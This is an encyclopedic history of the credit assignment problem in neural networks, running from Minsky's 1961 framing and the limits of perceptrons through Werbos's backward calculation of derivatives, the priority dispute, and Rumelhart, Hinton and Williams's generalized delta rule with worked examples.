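# Structural credit assignment and backpropagation, from Minsky's problem to the work of Werbos, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams

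## Why early neural networks could not train hidden units, 1961 to 1969

Structural credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each internal part of a learning system contributed to the system's success or failure. It arises whenever a single measure of performance has to guide changes to many parts, and it is the main difficulty in training an artificial neural network. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described the problem in general terms in 1961. Researchers now usually solve it with backpropagation, which calculates how a network's error would change with each of its adjustable numbers. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method widely known in 1986.

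A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds the products and converts the total into an output. Researchers of the 1960s mostly used threshold units, which output 1 when the total exceeds a fixed level and 0 otherwise. To train a network, they presented examples together with the desired outputs and changed the weights to reduce the error, a single number measuring how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

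Hidden units lie between the input units, which receive the example, and the output units, which give the network's answer. The training data specify the right answer for the output units but not the correct activity of the hidden units, which nobody knows in advance. By the early 1960s researchers had good methods for training output units, but none that worked reliably for hidden units.

### One result and a million decisions

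A program that plays chess or checkers makes a vast number of internal decisions before the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky asked how to divide the credit for a win among those decisions. Allen Newell, who worked on chess programs, had already doubted that the result of a game alone held enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available. Minsky agreed, and asked whether a machine could give each decision a millionth of the credit if a win depended on a million of them.

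Minsky thought that sharing credit equally among a machine's parts could sometimes work, provided the parts being adjusted were more or less independent. A useful part would then appear in more wins than losses whatever the other parts did, and averaging over many games would identify it. But machines with such independent parts are weak problem-solvers. When decisions feed into further decisions, the same small choice may help or hurt depending on the other choices, and equal sharing rewards blunders along with good moves. Minsky had the impression that many people working on "random neural nets" did "not feel the urgency of this problem".

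The same article describes a method for adjusting a black box that has many dials and one numerical reading. An operator nudges each dial slightly and notes how the reading changes, to estimate the gradient, which is the list of the reading's derivatives with respect to each dial. The operator then moves all the dials a little in the direction that raises the reading, and repeats the process. Minsky liked that the effort of finding this direction grows only in proportion to the number of dials. He doubted that the method would get far on hard problems, though, because there a small change in one dial usually makes either no difference or a large one. The landscape is mostly flat regions, which he called "mesas", where a search that takes small steps wanders aimlessly. He also assumed that nobody had a mathematical description of the box, which ruled out calculating the derivatives. That assumption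 is false for a neural network, since its designer can write down every step from input to output.

Minsky illustrated failed credit assignment with a program by Friedberg that was meant to write other programs. It generated a random sequence of 64 instructions, ran it on a simple task such as computing the logical AND of two bits, and recorded whether it succeeded. Each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear in the same places later. The machine did learn some extremely simple tasks, but it took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. After several modifications it was only a little worse than chance, and Minsky suspected that the changes had merely made the search more random. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so credit belongs to working groups such as subroutines, but Friedberg's scheme assigned credit to individual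 instructions.

Minsky's million decisions involve two questions that later writers separated. Temporal credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions or states in a sequence contributed to a later outcome, such as which move won the game. Structural credit assignment means deciding how much each internal component, such as a weight, contributed to an outcome, such as the choice of that move. Anderson (1986), in *Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems*, credits the two names to Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), and adds that Waterman had already distinguished the two in 1970. Tavakoli still treats them as distinct subproblems in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, and *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment* (2023) traces the temporal one back to Minsky's article.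 When a teacher marks every answer, as in most of the work that follows, the temporal question largely disappears, leaving the structural one.

### Two rules that need a target

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron was the best-known learning machine of the period. It had input units, a middle layer of "association units" and one or more output units. In its standard form, only the weights into the output units could change. The weights into the middle layer kept their initial values, which were either arbitrary or designed in advance.

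Write t for the target (the output the teacher wants), o for the output the unit gives, and xᵢ for the signal arriving on connection i. The perceptron rule is then

change in wᵢ = η (t − o) xᵢ

where η is a small positive number that sets the step size. If the output is right, t − o is zero and nothing happens. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the weights on its active connections go up; in the opposite case they go down. Rosenblatt proved that whenever some setting of these weights solves the task, the rule finds a solution after a finite number of corrections.

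Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, at Stanford, arrived at a close relative in 1960. They compared the target with the weighted total itself, before any threshold. Call that total s, so that s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … and the rule becomes

change in wᵢ = η (t − s) xᵢ

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, call this the delta rule and show why it works. Let the error be E = ½(t − s)². Changing wᵢ by a tiny amount changes s by xᵢ times that amount, so the derivative of E with respect to wᵢ is −(t − s)xᵢ. The rule changes each weight in proportion to the negative of this derivative. This is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. With no hidden units, the error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, and small enough steps lead to it.

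Both formulas require a target value, t. The teacher supplies t for output units, but it provides no target for hidden units. Rosenblatt (1962) noted that the desired response is given at the outset, while the desired state of an association unit, his term for a hidden unit, is unknown. The most one can ask is that the unit take some state that helps produce the desired response.

### A task that one unit cannot do

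It would not matter much if hidden units were a luxury. The standard demonstration that they are necessary is exclusive-or, the function whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. The four possible inputs impose four conditions:

- for inputs 0 and 0 the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ θ;
- for inputs 1 and 0 the output must be 1, so w₁ > θ;
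- for inputs 0 and 1 the output must be 1, so w₂ > θ;
- for inputs 1 and 1 the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

Since w₁ and w₂ each exceed θ, their sum exceeds 2θ, which is at least θ because θ is zero or more. So w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the condition for inputs 1 and 1. No choice of weights satisfies all the conditions, so no training rule can find one.

One hidden unit is enough to solve this problem. In a network that Rumelhart and colleagues wired by hand, each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with a weight of 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. The connection from the hidden unit to the output unit has a weight of −2.

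| Inputs | Total into hidden unit | Hidden output | Total into output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

The hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and its strong negative weight then cancels their combined effect. A person had to work out this solution. The network can represent it, but neither the perceptron rule nor the delta rule could train the hidden unit to detect both inputs together from examples of exclusive-or alone.

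Researchers already knew about these problems by 1969. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, quotes a review by J. K. Hawkins from the same 1961 journal volume as Minsky's article. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show how little a single layer could do, and observed that multiple layers could produce any logical function. But he wrote that there was no general criterion for training the intermediate layers.

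### Inventing targets for hidden units

Rosenblatt tried to supply the missing targets for hidden units by working backward from the output units, and called the result a "back-propagating error correction procedure". It has little in common with modern backpropagation beyond the name. He required the correction to a hidden unit to depend only on the unit's own signals, its outgoing weights and the errors at the units it connects to. He proved that a deterministic procedure can fail under this restriction. His example has two inputs, two hidden units and two output units, and all the weights start equal. The two hidden units are always in the same state and receive the same corrections, so they stay identical, but the task requires them to differ.

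His remedy was chance. For each output unit that gives a wrong answer, the procedure considers every hidden unit with a connection to it:

- if the hidden unit is on and is pushing the output the wrong way, mark it to be turned off, with probability p₁;
- if it is off and would push the output the right way, mark it to be turned on, with probability p₂;
- if it is off and its outgoing weight is zero or has the wrong sign, mark it to be turned on anyway, with a smaller probability p₃.

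The marks on each hidden unit add up to a makeshift error signal, and the ordinary perceptron rule then corrects the unit's incoming weights. The small probability p₃ keeps units from dropping out permanently just because their outgoing weight once had the wrong sign.

Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds a solution in finite time with probability 1, provided that a solution exists and the weights into the output units stay within bounds. The guarantee is weak because the proof relies on the hidden layer eventually reaching a workable arrangement by chance and staying there long enough for the output weights to settle, and it puts no useful limit on how long that takes. Rosenblatt pointed out that varying every weight at random would also succeed eventually.

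In simulations on small perceptrons trained to distinguish horizontal bars from vertical ones, the procedure helped in some configurations. With 20 hidden units, each receiving 50 connections, the networks did worse than a rival design when the hidden weights were fixed but came to outperform it when those weights could be adjusted. But if the hidden weights changed too readily, the system became unstable, because they changed again before the output weights had adapted to them. Rosenblatt therefore corrected the output weights first and changed the hidden weights only if the error persisted. Anderson later tested old and new methods on a common task, and the algorithms of the 1980s learned it far more successfully than the earlier ones, including Rosenblatt's.

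Widrow's group built a machine called MADALINE, short for "many Adalines", from trainable units called Adalines. In the simplest version, several Adalines fed a fixed majority vote. Suppose three Adalines vote, the right answer is 1, and two have voted 0. Only one more vote for 1 is needed, so the rule picks the Adaline that needs the smallest change, which is whichever of the two that voted 0 has a total closer to its threshold, and trains it to output 1. This works because the vote is fixed, so the designer knows exactly which changes to the hidden units' outputs would correct the answer.

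In 1962 Widrow extended the idea to networks whose second layer was adjustable too. As Anderson describes it, the procedure searches for the smallest set of hidden units whose alteration would remove the error. If several sets tie, it chooses the one that needs the smallest total change in weights, and it adjusts the output units only if no combination of hidden changes works. Widrow reported success with three hidden units and one output unit, but the number of possible combinations grows from seven with three hidden units to more than a billion with thirty. The least disruptive change for one example also may not be useful for a hidden unit to learn. Widrow told Olazaran that his group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general rule for two adjustable layers.

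### Why a threshold gives no guidance

The delta rule follows the derivative of the error, which doesn't work for the weights into a hidden threshold unit because a small change in one of them usually leaves the error unchanged. In the hand-wired network with both inputs on, for example, the hidden unit's total is 2 and its threshold is 1.5. Lowering one of its incoming weights from 1 to 0.9 reduces the total to 1.9, but the unit still outputs 1 and the error stays the same. Lowering the weight further has no effect on the error until the weight reaches 0.5, when the hidden unit switches off and the network's answer changes from right to wrong.

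A threshold unit's output is a step function, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite. A zero derivative does not show which way to move a weight or whether the weight matters. Threshold units therefore produce the flat regions that Minsky called mesas. Widrow and Hoff had avoided them by measuring the error before the threshold, but that requires a target for the weighted total, and hidden units have no targets. The solution was to replace the step with a smooth curve, a change that Paul Werbos later urged on Minsky.

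### What Minsky and Papert proved

In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert, his colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines can and cannot compute. The machine they analysed had a fixed layer of association units, each computing a function of a limited number of points in an image, and one threshold unit that combined their outputs using trainable weights. Without the limit there would have been nothing to prove, because a single association unit could have examined the whole image and solved the problem by itself. They called the largest number of points connected to any one association unit the "order" of the perceptron.

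The parity task, which generalises exclusive-or, is to decide whether an image of N points has an odd number of black points. Minsky and Papert proved that this task requires order N, meaning that at least one association unit must take in the entire image.

1. Any function of k black-or-white points is a polynomial of degree at most k in those points, so the total reaching the output unit is also a polynomial of degree at most k.
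2. Shuffling the points does not alter parity. One can therefore average the total over all shufflings and still have something that lies above the threshold for odd images and below it for even ones.
3. The average depends only on n, the number of black points, and is a polynomial in n of degree at most k.
4. As n runs from 0 to N, this polynomial has to cross the threshold N times, and a polynomial that does so has degree at least N. So k is at least N.

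When N = 2, the task is exclusive-or, and the hidden unit in the hand-wired network is the one that must receive input from both points.

Minsky and Papert also proved that perceptrons whose association units each cover only a small region cannot tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. One example is a figure with three long parallel bars. A short link at the left end joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom bar, and a link at the right end does the same. The figure is connected if the two links differ and disconnected if they match, so the perceptron would have to compute exclusive-or. No association unit covers both ends, so the total is a sum of separate contributions from the left and right, and the four inequalities show that no such sum can work. Removing the restriction to small regions does not solve the problem, because the order that connectedness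 requires grows without limit as the image gets larger.

All these theorems concern one layer of trainable weights. Minsky and Papert did not prove that networks with trainable hidden units were incapable of such tasks. They had pointed out, as Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge, that some recoding of the input will support any mapping if there are enough hidden units. Their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the perceptron to many layers would prove sterile, and they described confirming or rejecting this as an important research problem.

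Two of the three American groups whose decline Olazaran traced had left neural network research before *Perceptrons* appeared, which is evidence against the popular account that the book killed the field. Widrow had lost his enthusiasm by about 1966, when the delta rule was proving useful in adaptive antennas. At the Stanford Research Institute, Nils Nilsson and Charles Rosen had also failed to train more than one layer and were running out of money, and around the same time they turned to building a robot. Minsky told Olazaran that their perceptron project was by then "really dead". Rosenblatt, who led the third group, carried on in growing isolation.

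Olazaran goes further and argues that the book came to count as a refutation because the controversy had already closed against neural networks, not the other way round. He writes from a school of sociology which holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, so that conclusion is partly built into his approach. The dates and interviews don't depend on that approach, but they do not rule out some influence by Minsky. His criticisms were in print from 1961, he had been a consultant to the Stanford Research Institute group, and the group hired one of his former students for its change of direction. The book alone explains fairly little of the collapse in the mid-1960s. It may explain more of the long quiet period afterwards, and in 1986 Anderson still cited its analysis in support of a major criticism of the whole neural network approach.

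## Werbos and the backward calculation of derivatives, 1970 to 1982

Once smooth curves replace the thresholds, calculus gives the effect of any weight on the error, so nobody has to find it by trial, as with the dials on Minsky's black box. But a weight near the input affects the error through many later units, and calculating its effect along each route separately soon becomes impossible. Neural network researchers of the 1960s had no systematic way to add up these effects. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked one out in the early 1970s. By then control engineers and a Finnish student had found much the same procedure for other purposes, and people still argue over who deserves the credit.

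### Direct and total effects

Werbos, in *Backpropagation Through Time* (1990), explains the idea with two equations, calculated in this order:

z₂ = 4·z₁

z₃ = 3·z₁ + 5·z₂

Suppose z₁ rises by 1. If z₂ stayed the same, z₃ would rise by 3. This is the direct effect, which the ordinary partial derivative measures. But z₂ rises by 4, and each unit of z₂ adds 5 to z₃, so z₃ rises by another 20. The total effect is 23. Werbos calls the total effect of one quantity on a later one, both direct and indirect, an ordered derivative.

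His chain rule for ordered derivatives covers any number of quantities z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, each calculated from earlier ones and leading to a final result E. In a neural network these quantities include the weights and the activities of the units, and E is the error. With ∂⁺ for a total effect and ∂ for a direct one, the rule is

∂⁺E/∂zᵢ = ∂E/∂zᵢ + Σ (∂⁺E/∂zⱼ)(∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ), summed over every j greater than i.

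The first term is the direct effect of zᵢ on E. For each later quantity zⱼ, the sum adds the direct effect of zᵢ on zⱼ multiplied by the total effect of zⱼ on E.

The total effects on the right-hand side all belong to later quantities, so the calculation has to run from last to first. In the example, z₃ is the final result:

1. The effect of z₃ on itself is 1.
2. z₂ feeds only into z₃, with a direct effect of 5, so its total effect is 5 × 1 = 5.
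3. z₁ feeds into z₃ with a direct effect of 3 and into z₂ with a direct effect of 4, so its total effect is 3 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 23.

The last step reuses the 5 from the step before instead of retracing how z₂ affects z₃. With three quantities this saves almost nothing, but in a large system it makes the calculation possible. The alternative is to multiply the direct effects along each path and add the products. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, points out that this work typically grows exponentially with the depth of the system. In a network with ten layers of ten units, each connected to every unit in the next layer, ten billion paths lead from the first layer to the last, but there are only 900 connections. The backward calculation passes over each connection once, and this single pass gives the derivative of E with respect to every earlier quantity, including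 all the weights.

None of this needed new calculus. Liu notes in an essay on the history of the method that Leibniz had the chain rule in 1676. Werbos complained that people applied the rule without stating the conditions under which it holds, and that such calculations easily go wrong in complicated systems.

### What a gradient costs

Nudging the weights one at a time is much simpler to program. The program runs the network once, changes one weight slightly, runs the network again, and divides the change in the error by the change in the weight. This gives one derivative, so a network with a million weights needs a million extra runs for each small update. Minsky had once experimented with a similar method in an unpublished "jitters" machine that, according to Werbos, estimated one derivative per cycle by changing selected variables and observing the result.

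Each run of the million-weight network takes about a million multiplications, one per weight, so finding the gradient by nudging each weight in turn takes about a trillion. The backward pass takes roughly two multiplications per weight: one to carry the effect back across the connection and one to get the weight's own derivative. The forward and backward passes together therefore take about three million. Griewank gives the same factor for any calculation built from additions and multiplications. Finding the gradient takes about three times as many multiplications as computing the function itself, however many variables there are. In 1982 the optimisation researcher Phil Wolfe said that the ratio is usually 1.5, and that it was a common misconception that it is n + 1 for n variables.

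The backward calculation takes this little computation only when there is a single final result. If a system has many results and the derivatives of each are needed, the computation grows in proportion to their number. A network in training has a single final result because the error combines all its outputs into one number. Credit assignment had looked so hard to Minsky because of this same reduction to one number.

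The backward calculation saves time but needs more memory, because it uses the intermediate values of the forward pass in reverse order. The computer must either store these values or calculate some of them again. Griewank recalls that this was a big concern when computers had little memory.

The method also has requirements that nudging does not. The user must know the function that each step computes, which rules out Minsky's black box. Every function must be continuous and differentiable, which rules out threshold units. Finally, the quantities must be calculable one after another. A network with loops can meet this requirement if the activity of each unit at each moment counts as a separate quantity. Systems in which several quantities determine one another simultaneously need an extension of the rule. Werbos (1988), in *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent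 Gas Market Model*, describes applying such an extension in 1981 to a model of natural gas markets at the US Department of Energy. He checked the conclusions by nudging the model and advised anyone programming the method to test their derivatives the same way.

### Control engineers and rounding errors

Control engineers of the early 1960s had a closely related problem. Suppose a driver wants to stop at a certain spot while using little fuel, and chooses how hard to press the pedal at each moment. Each choice affects the car's speed and position at every later moment, but the result, measured by the fuel used and the distance from the spot, is known only at the end. The engineers' adjoint method simulates the trip forward, then works backward from the end to calculate how much a small change in the car's speed or position at each moment would alter the result. The effect of each press of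 the pedal can be calculated from these values. Successive moments of the trip correspond to successive layers of a network.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network researcher and a leading advocate for the method's precursors, traces it in *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014) to Kelley in 1960 and Bryson in 1961, and credits Dreyfus with a simplified derivation in 1962 that used only the chain rule. He notes that these methods passed derivatives back one stage at a time using full matrices, and did not explicitly address connections that skip stages or the computation that could be saved when most connections are missing. Werbos knew of related work in control theory and cited it in his thesis. He later wrote that he could have derived his rule by extending that work, but found it easier to prove the rule directly.

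Seppo Linnainmaa came to the procedure while studying rounding errors for his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki. A computer rounds the result of each operation, and each small error affects the calculations that follow. The error in the final answer is approximately the sum of all the rounding errors, each multiplied by the derivative of the answer with respect to the step where it arose. Linnainmaa calculated these derivatives backward from the answer. In effect, he solved structural credit assignment for arithmetic operations instead of weights. According to Schmidhuber, the thesis was apparently the first to describe explicitly an efficient method for arbitrary networks of calculations, though Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks.

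Hardly anyone noticed Linnainmaa's thesis, which was in Finnish, and he published some of its results in English only in 1976. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate gradients, and there was little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank also names Ostrovskii, who used the method on models of chemical processes. By Griewank's account, Ostrovskii discovered it about five years before Linnainmaa, although the publication dates from 1971. Griewank reinvented the method in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as much computation as the function itself.

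### A thesis on nationalism

Werbos says he started by translating Freud's ideas about the brain into mathematics, in *How Freud Gave Us Backpropagation and Links to Jung*, a post on the blog he writes as drpauljohn (2025). As he understood Freud, if one neuron leads to another by association, "psychic energy" flows back from the second to the first. He published a linear version of the idea, which he later called clumsy, in 1968 and circulated a nonlinear one in 1971 and 1972. The best evidence for these dates is his 1972 thesis proposal, which he has since put online.

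Werbos wrote in 1990 that the Harvard faculty's concern about such complex calculations was legitimate, and that he proved his chain rule to meet it. He has been less forgiving in interviews. In the 2021 Mind Matters News podcast *Dr. Paul Werbos*, he recalled showing the algorithm to the control theorist Larry Ho, who replied, "Not in a million years would this ever work." In a 1993 interview that Liu quotes at length, he said that the committee first demanded theorems and later told him that the method would work but was too trivial for a doctorate. Ho is on the committee in the 1993 interview but not in the podcast. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Hecht-Nielsen in 1989 named Werbos's thesis and a textbook by Bryson and Ho as the two earliest known instances of backpropagation.

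The story that Werbos offered Minsky the solution and co-authorship also rests only on Werbos's recollection. He says that he needed a sponsor, told Minsky that differentiable units would make multilayer networks trainable, and proposed that they publish this answer to *Perceptrons* together. According to Werbos, Minsky refused because he feared for his reputation if he contradicted biologists, who held that neurons produce only 1s and 0s. Minsky told Olazaran that he knew Werbos had thought of the idea, but he gave technical reasons for passing it over. He called it trivial, complained that it converged slowly and tended to get stuck, and said, "I didn't consider it practical."

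Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, saved Werbos's doctorate. Deutsch had a theory of nationalism and social communication that his graduate students had repeatedly failed to fit to data, and he persuaded the committee that fitting it successfully would be enough for the degree. Werbos wrote in 1988 that much of the scientific community had then regarded neural networks as neither interesting nor acceptable, so he generalised his method to suit conventional forecasting. In his 1974 thesis he used the method to estimate Deutsch's models with statistical techniques more advanced than ordinary least squares, which would otherwise have taken too much computing time. He then built the method into a statistics package at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

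Werbos appears to have supplied a general method in his thesis without training a neural network. He said in 2021 that the first application "was not actually the neural nets", and Schmidhuber says the thesis discusses them only in a preliminary way, in a single section. The thesis did contain worked computational examples, which Werbos's defenders sometimes cite, but the ones on record are forecasting models.

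The title, *Beyond Regression: New Tools for Prediction and Analysis in the Behavioral Sciences*, gave neural network researchers little reason to read the thesis. Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition, recalled that Werbos visited him in 1975 and enthusiastically lent him a copy, which was soon buried under other papers. Kanal later wondered whether a title about training multilayer networks would have made a difference. Werbos mentioned the method in a 1978 journal article, but the appendix explaining how to use it was cut because of page limits.

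Werbos finally presented the method to a wider audience at a conference in 1981, and the paper came out the next year. *Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (Werbos, 1982) lists artificial intelligence and neuron modelling among the method's uses, after the sensitivity analysis of models, statistical estimation and optimisation. Readers who wanted the derivations had to request a separate report from the Department of Energy. Schmidhuber nevertheless says that, as far as he knows, this paper was the first to apply the efficient method specifically to neural networks.

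### The priority dispute

Werbos was not the first to derive the backward calculation, since Linnainmaa's thesis and the work in control theory came earlier. His claim to have brought it to neural networks is stronger. In a 2006 chapter, *Backwards Differentiation in AD and Neural Nets*, he modestly wrote that he "may even claim to have originated" the neural network strand of the work. According to the 2025 blog post, he won an award for "the original discovery of backpropagation", a description that is harder to defend.

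Even the modest claim is disputed. Shun'ichi Amari, a Japanese mathematician, was working on gradient descent for multi-stage systems in 1967. Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) lists him as a precursor, among those who discussed minimising errors by gradient descent, but credits Linnainmaa with the explicit, efficient backward calculation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI*, promotes Alexander Galushkin, whose monograph appeared in Moscow in 1974, the same year as Werbos's thesis. The post is partisan, and Schmidhuber's long 2014 list of precursors does not include Galushkin.

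Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method known, whether or not any of them invented it. Rumelhart said in a 1995 interview that he had "no idea" of Werbos's work when he arrived at the method. He accepted that Amari had probably found it too, but said that earlier discoverers had not done anything with it, and conceded that "maybe we should have done better scholarship". In an earlier round of the dispute, reported in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton wrote, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation." Liu argues that Werbos has both priority and "paternity", meaning that later work descends from his. The claim of paternity is doubtful, because Rumelhart reached the method independently and, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, nobody appreciated Werbos's work until David Parker, another rediscoverer, came across it.

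The argument resumed in October 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Fortune (2024) reported complaints from Schmidhuber and others that the prize overlooked Werbos and Amari. Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of neural network theory, made a similar case in a mailing-list message, *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. By Werbos's account, Grossberg had told him in the 1970s that his work was either already done or wrong. Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* quotes Grossberg now giving Werbos "modern priority" and saying that Werbos had not marketed his work well. In March 2025, replying to an announcement titled *IAIFI Research Panel*, Schmidhuber called the award a prize "for plagiarism" of Amari and the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko. He accepted that the original failure to cite them may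 have been unintentional, but argued that leaving them out of later surveys made it deliberate.

The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) states that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" a scheme that others had already applied to related problems, and cites Linnainmaa's thesis and Werbos's 1982 paper. The committee considered it more important that the three had trained networks with a hidden layer to do tasks that are impossible without one. Marcus, a critic of Hinton, read the Nobel citation as honouring him for inventing backpropagation, which the committee's account does not support.

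## Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams train hidden units, 1985 to 1988

David Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, arrived at backpropagation in 1982 by extending the delta rule. He worked out the derivatives as if every unit were linear, then replaced the linear functions with smooth nonlinear ones. Geoffrey Hinton explained why he thought it would fail and worked on an alternative, the Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off partly at random. Rumelhart prepared slides on backpropagation for a meeting in 1983 but decided at the last minute to talk about something else. Hinton returned to the method after spending more than a year trying to improve Boltzmann machines. None of his students would program it, because they thought it absurd to assume that neurons send each other real numbers, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

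By 1985 David Parker and Yann Le Cun had similar methods. Rumelhart and colleagues credit Parker with deriving his independently, under the name "learning-logic", and describe the scheme Le Cun published in Paris that June as "roughly similar". Werbos had the calculation before any of them, so the experiments were the more original part of Rumelhart and colleagues' work. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams argue that their procedure differs from earlier ones, such as the perceptron rule, because it creates useful new features in the hidden units.

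### The generalized delta rule

The units in these experiments are logistic units. If s is a unit's total input, its output is

o = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is a smooth, S-shaped version of the threshold. The output is close to 0 when s is very negative, 0.5 when s is 0, and close to 1 when s is large. The slope is o(1 − o), which is greatest in the middle and approaches zero at both ends. Each unit also has a bias, a threshold with its sign reversed, which the program trains like any other weight.

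The error for one example is half the sum of (t − o)² over the output units, where t is the target and o is the unit's output. Training on the example takes four steps.

1. Set the input units to the example and calculate the output of every other unit, layer by layer. This is the forward pass.
2. Give each output unit the error signal δ = (t − o) · o(1 − o).
3. Work backward through the hidden layers. For each hidden unit, multiply the error signal of every unit it feeds by the weight of the connection to that unit, and add the products. The hidden unit's error signal is o(1 − o) times this sum.
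4. Change each weight by η × (error signal of the receiving unit) × (output of the sending unit), where η is the learning rate.

Rumelhart and colleagues called the whole procedure the generalized delta rule because step 4 has the same form as the delta rule. The methods of the 1960s lacked step 3. Rosenblatt and Widrow had tried to decide what state a hidden unit should be in, but backpropagation does not need such a target. It calculates how fast the error would fall if the hidden unit's total input rose, which is enough to determine which way to move each incoming weight and by how much.

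### One update by hand

An example network has one input unit, two hidden units and one output unit, with no biases. The input and target are both 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The weights from the input unit to the hidden units are 0.5 and −0.5, and the weights from those hidden units to the output unit are 1 and −1.

The hidden units' outputs are 0.6225 and 0.3775. The total into the output unit is 0.6225 − 0.3775 = 0.245, which gives an output of about 0.561. The output unit's error signal is (1 − 0.561) × 0.561 × 0.439, or about 0.108. Both hidden units have a slope of 0.235, because their outputs are equally far from 0.5. The error signal is 0.235 × 1 × 0.108, or about +0.025, for the first hidden unit and 0.235 × (−1) × 0.108, or about −0.025, for the second.

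| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| Error signal | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Incoming weight, before and after | 0.5 → 0.513 | −0.5 → −0.513 |
| Outgoing weight, before and after | 1 → 1.034 | −1 → −0.980 |

With the new weights the network's output is about 0.569, slightly closer to the target.

The hidden units get opposite credit because they push the output in opposite directions. The output is too low, and more activity in the first hidden unit would raise it, so the rule strengthens that unit's response to the input. More activity in the second would lower the output further, so the rule makes that unit less active. The teacher supplied only the target value of 1 for the output unit, and the rule used the outgoing weights to divide the credit between the hidden units.

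### Random starts and momentum

Hinton's first objection to backpropagation, in 1982, was Rosenblatt's example of hidden units that start with equal weights. Backpropagation gives such units identical error signals, so their weights stay equal. In the 1986 experiments, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams avoided this by starting each weight at a small random value between −0.3 and 0.3. Backpropagation needs no random choices after that, whereas Rosenblatt's remedy required them at every correction.

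Speed was another problem. The error surface often contains long ravines that are steep across but slope gently along the floor. Large steps bounce from wall to wall, and steps small enough to avoid this make very slow progress along the floor. Momentum adds to each weight change a fraction α of the previous change:

new change = η × error signal × sending unit's output + α × previous change

With momentum, weight changes that keep reversing largely cancel, while changes in a consistent direction build up. In most of the 1985 simulations, the momentum coefficient α was about 0.9. With α at 0.9, a constant gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as it would without momentum.

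The slope factor o(1 − o) makes the error signal small whenever a unit's output is near 0 or 1, even if that output is wrong. If the target is 1 and the output is 0.01, the error signal is only about 0.01, less than a tenth of the one in the worked example, although the mistake is more than twice as large. Rumelhart and colleagues liked the fact that weights change most for units near 0.5, which are not yet committed to being on or off, and thought this helped keep learning stable. A later textbook chapter, *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation*, recommends measuring error with cross-entropy instead, because its derivative cancels the slope factor at the output units and leaves an error signal of t − o.

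### Exclusive-or, parity and symmetry

The published exclusive-or run used one hidden unit, direct connections from the inputs to the output unit, and a learning rate of 0.5. It took 558 sweeps through the four examples. A logistic unit can reach 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so in practice the targets were 0.1 and 0.9. The trained network was roughly a mirror image of the hand-wired one. Its hidden unit came on when neither input was on and turned the output unit off, while the direct connections turned the output unit off when both inputs were on.

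Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, measured how the number of hidden units and the learning rate affected learning time. At a learning rate of 0.25, the average fell from about 245 presentations with two hidden units to about 120 with 32. With eight hidden units, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to 68. Rates above 0.75 made learning unstable.

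Minsky and Papert had proved that a perceptron computing parity needs at least one association unit that takes in the whole image. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on parity with four inputs and four hidden units. Each hidden unit was connected to all the inputs, and the inputs had no direct connections to the output. At a learning rate of 0.5, the network reached a solution after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. In this solution, the number of active hidden units equalled the number of inputs that were off, regardless of which inputs those were. The hidden units' weights to the output unit alternated in sign, so their contributions cancelled when an even number of them were active and left a nonzero sum when an odd number were.

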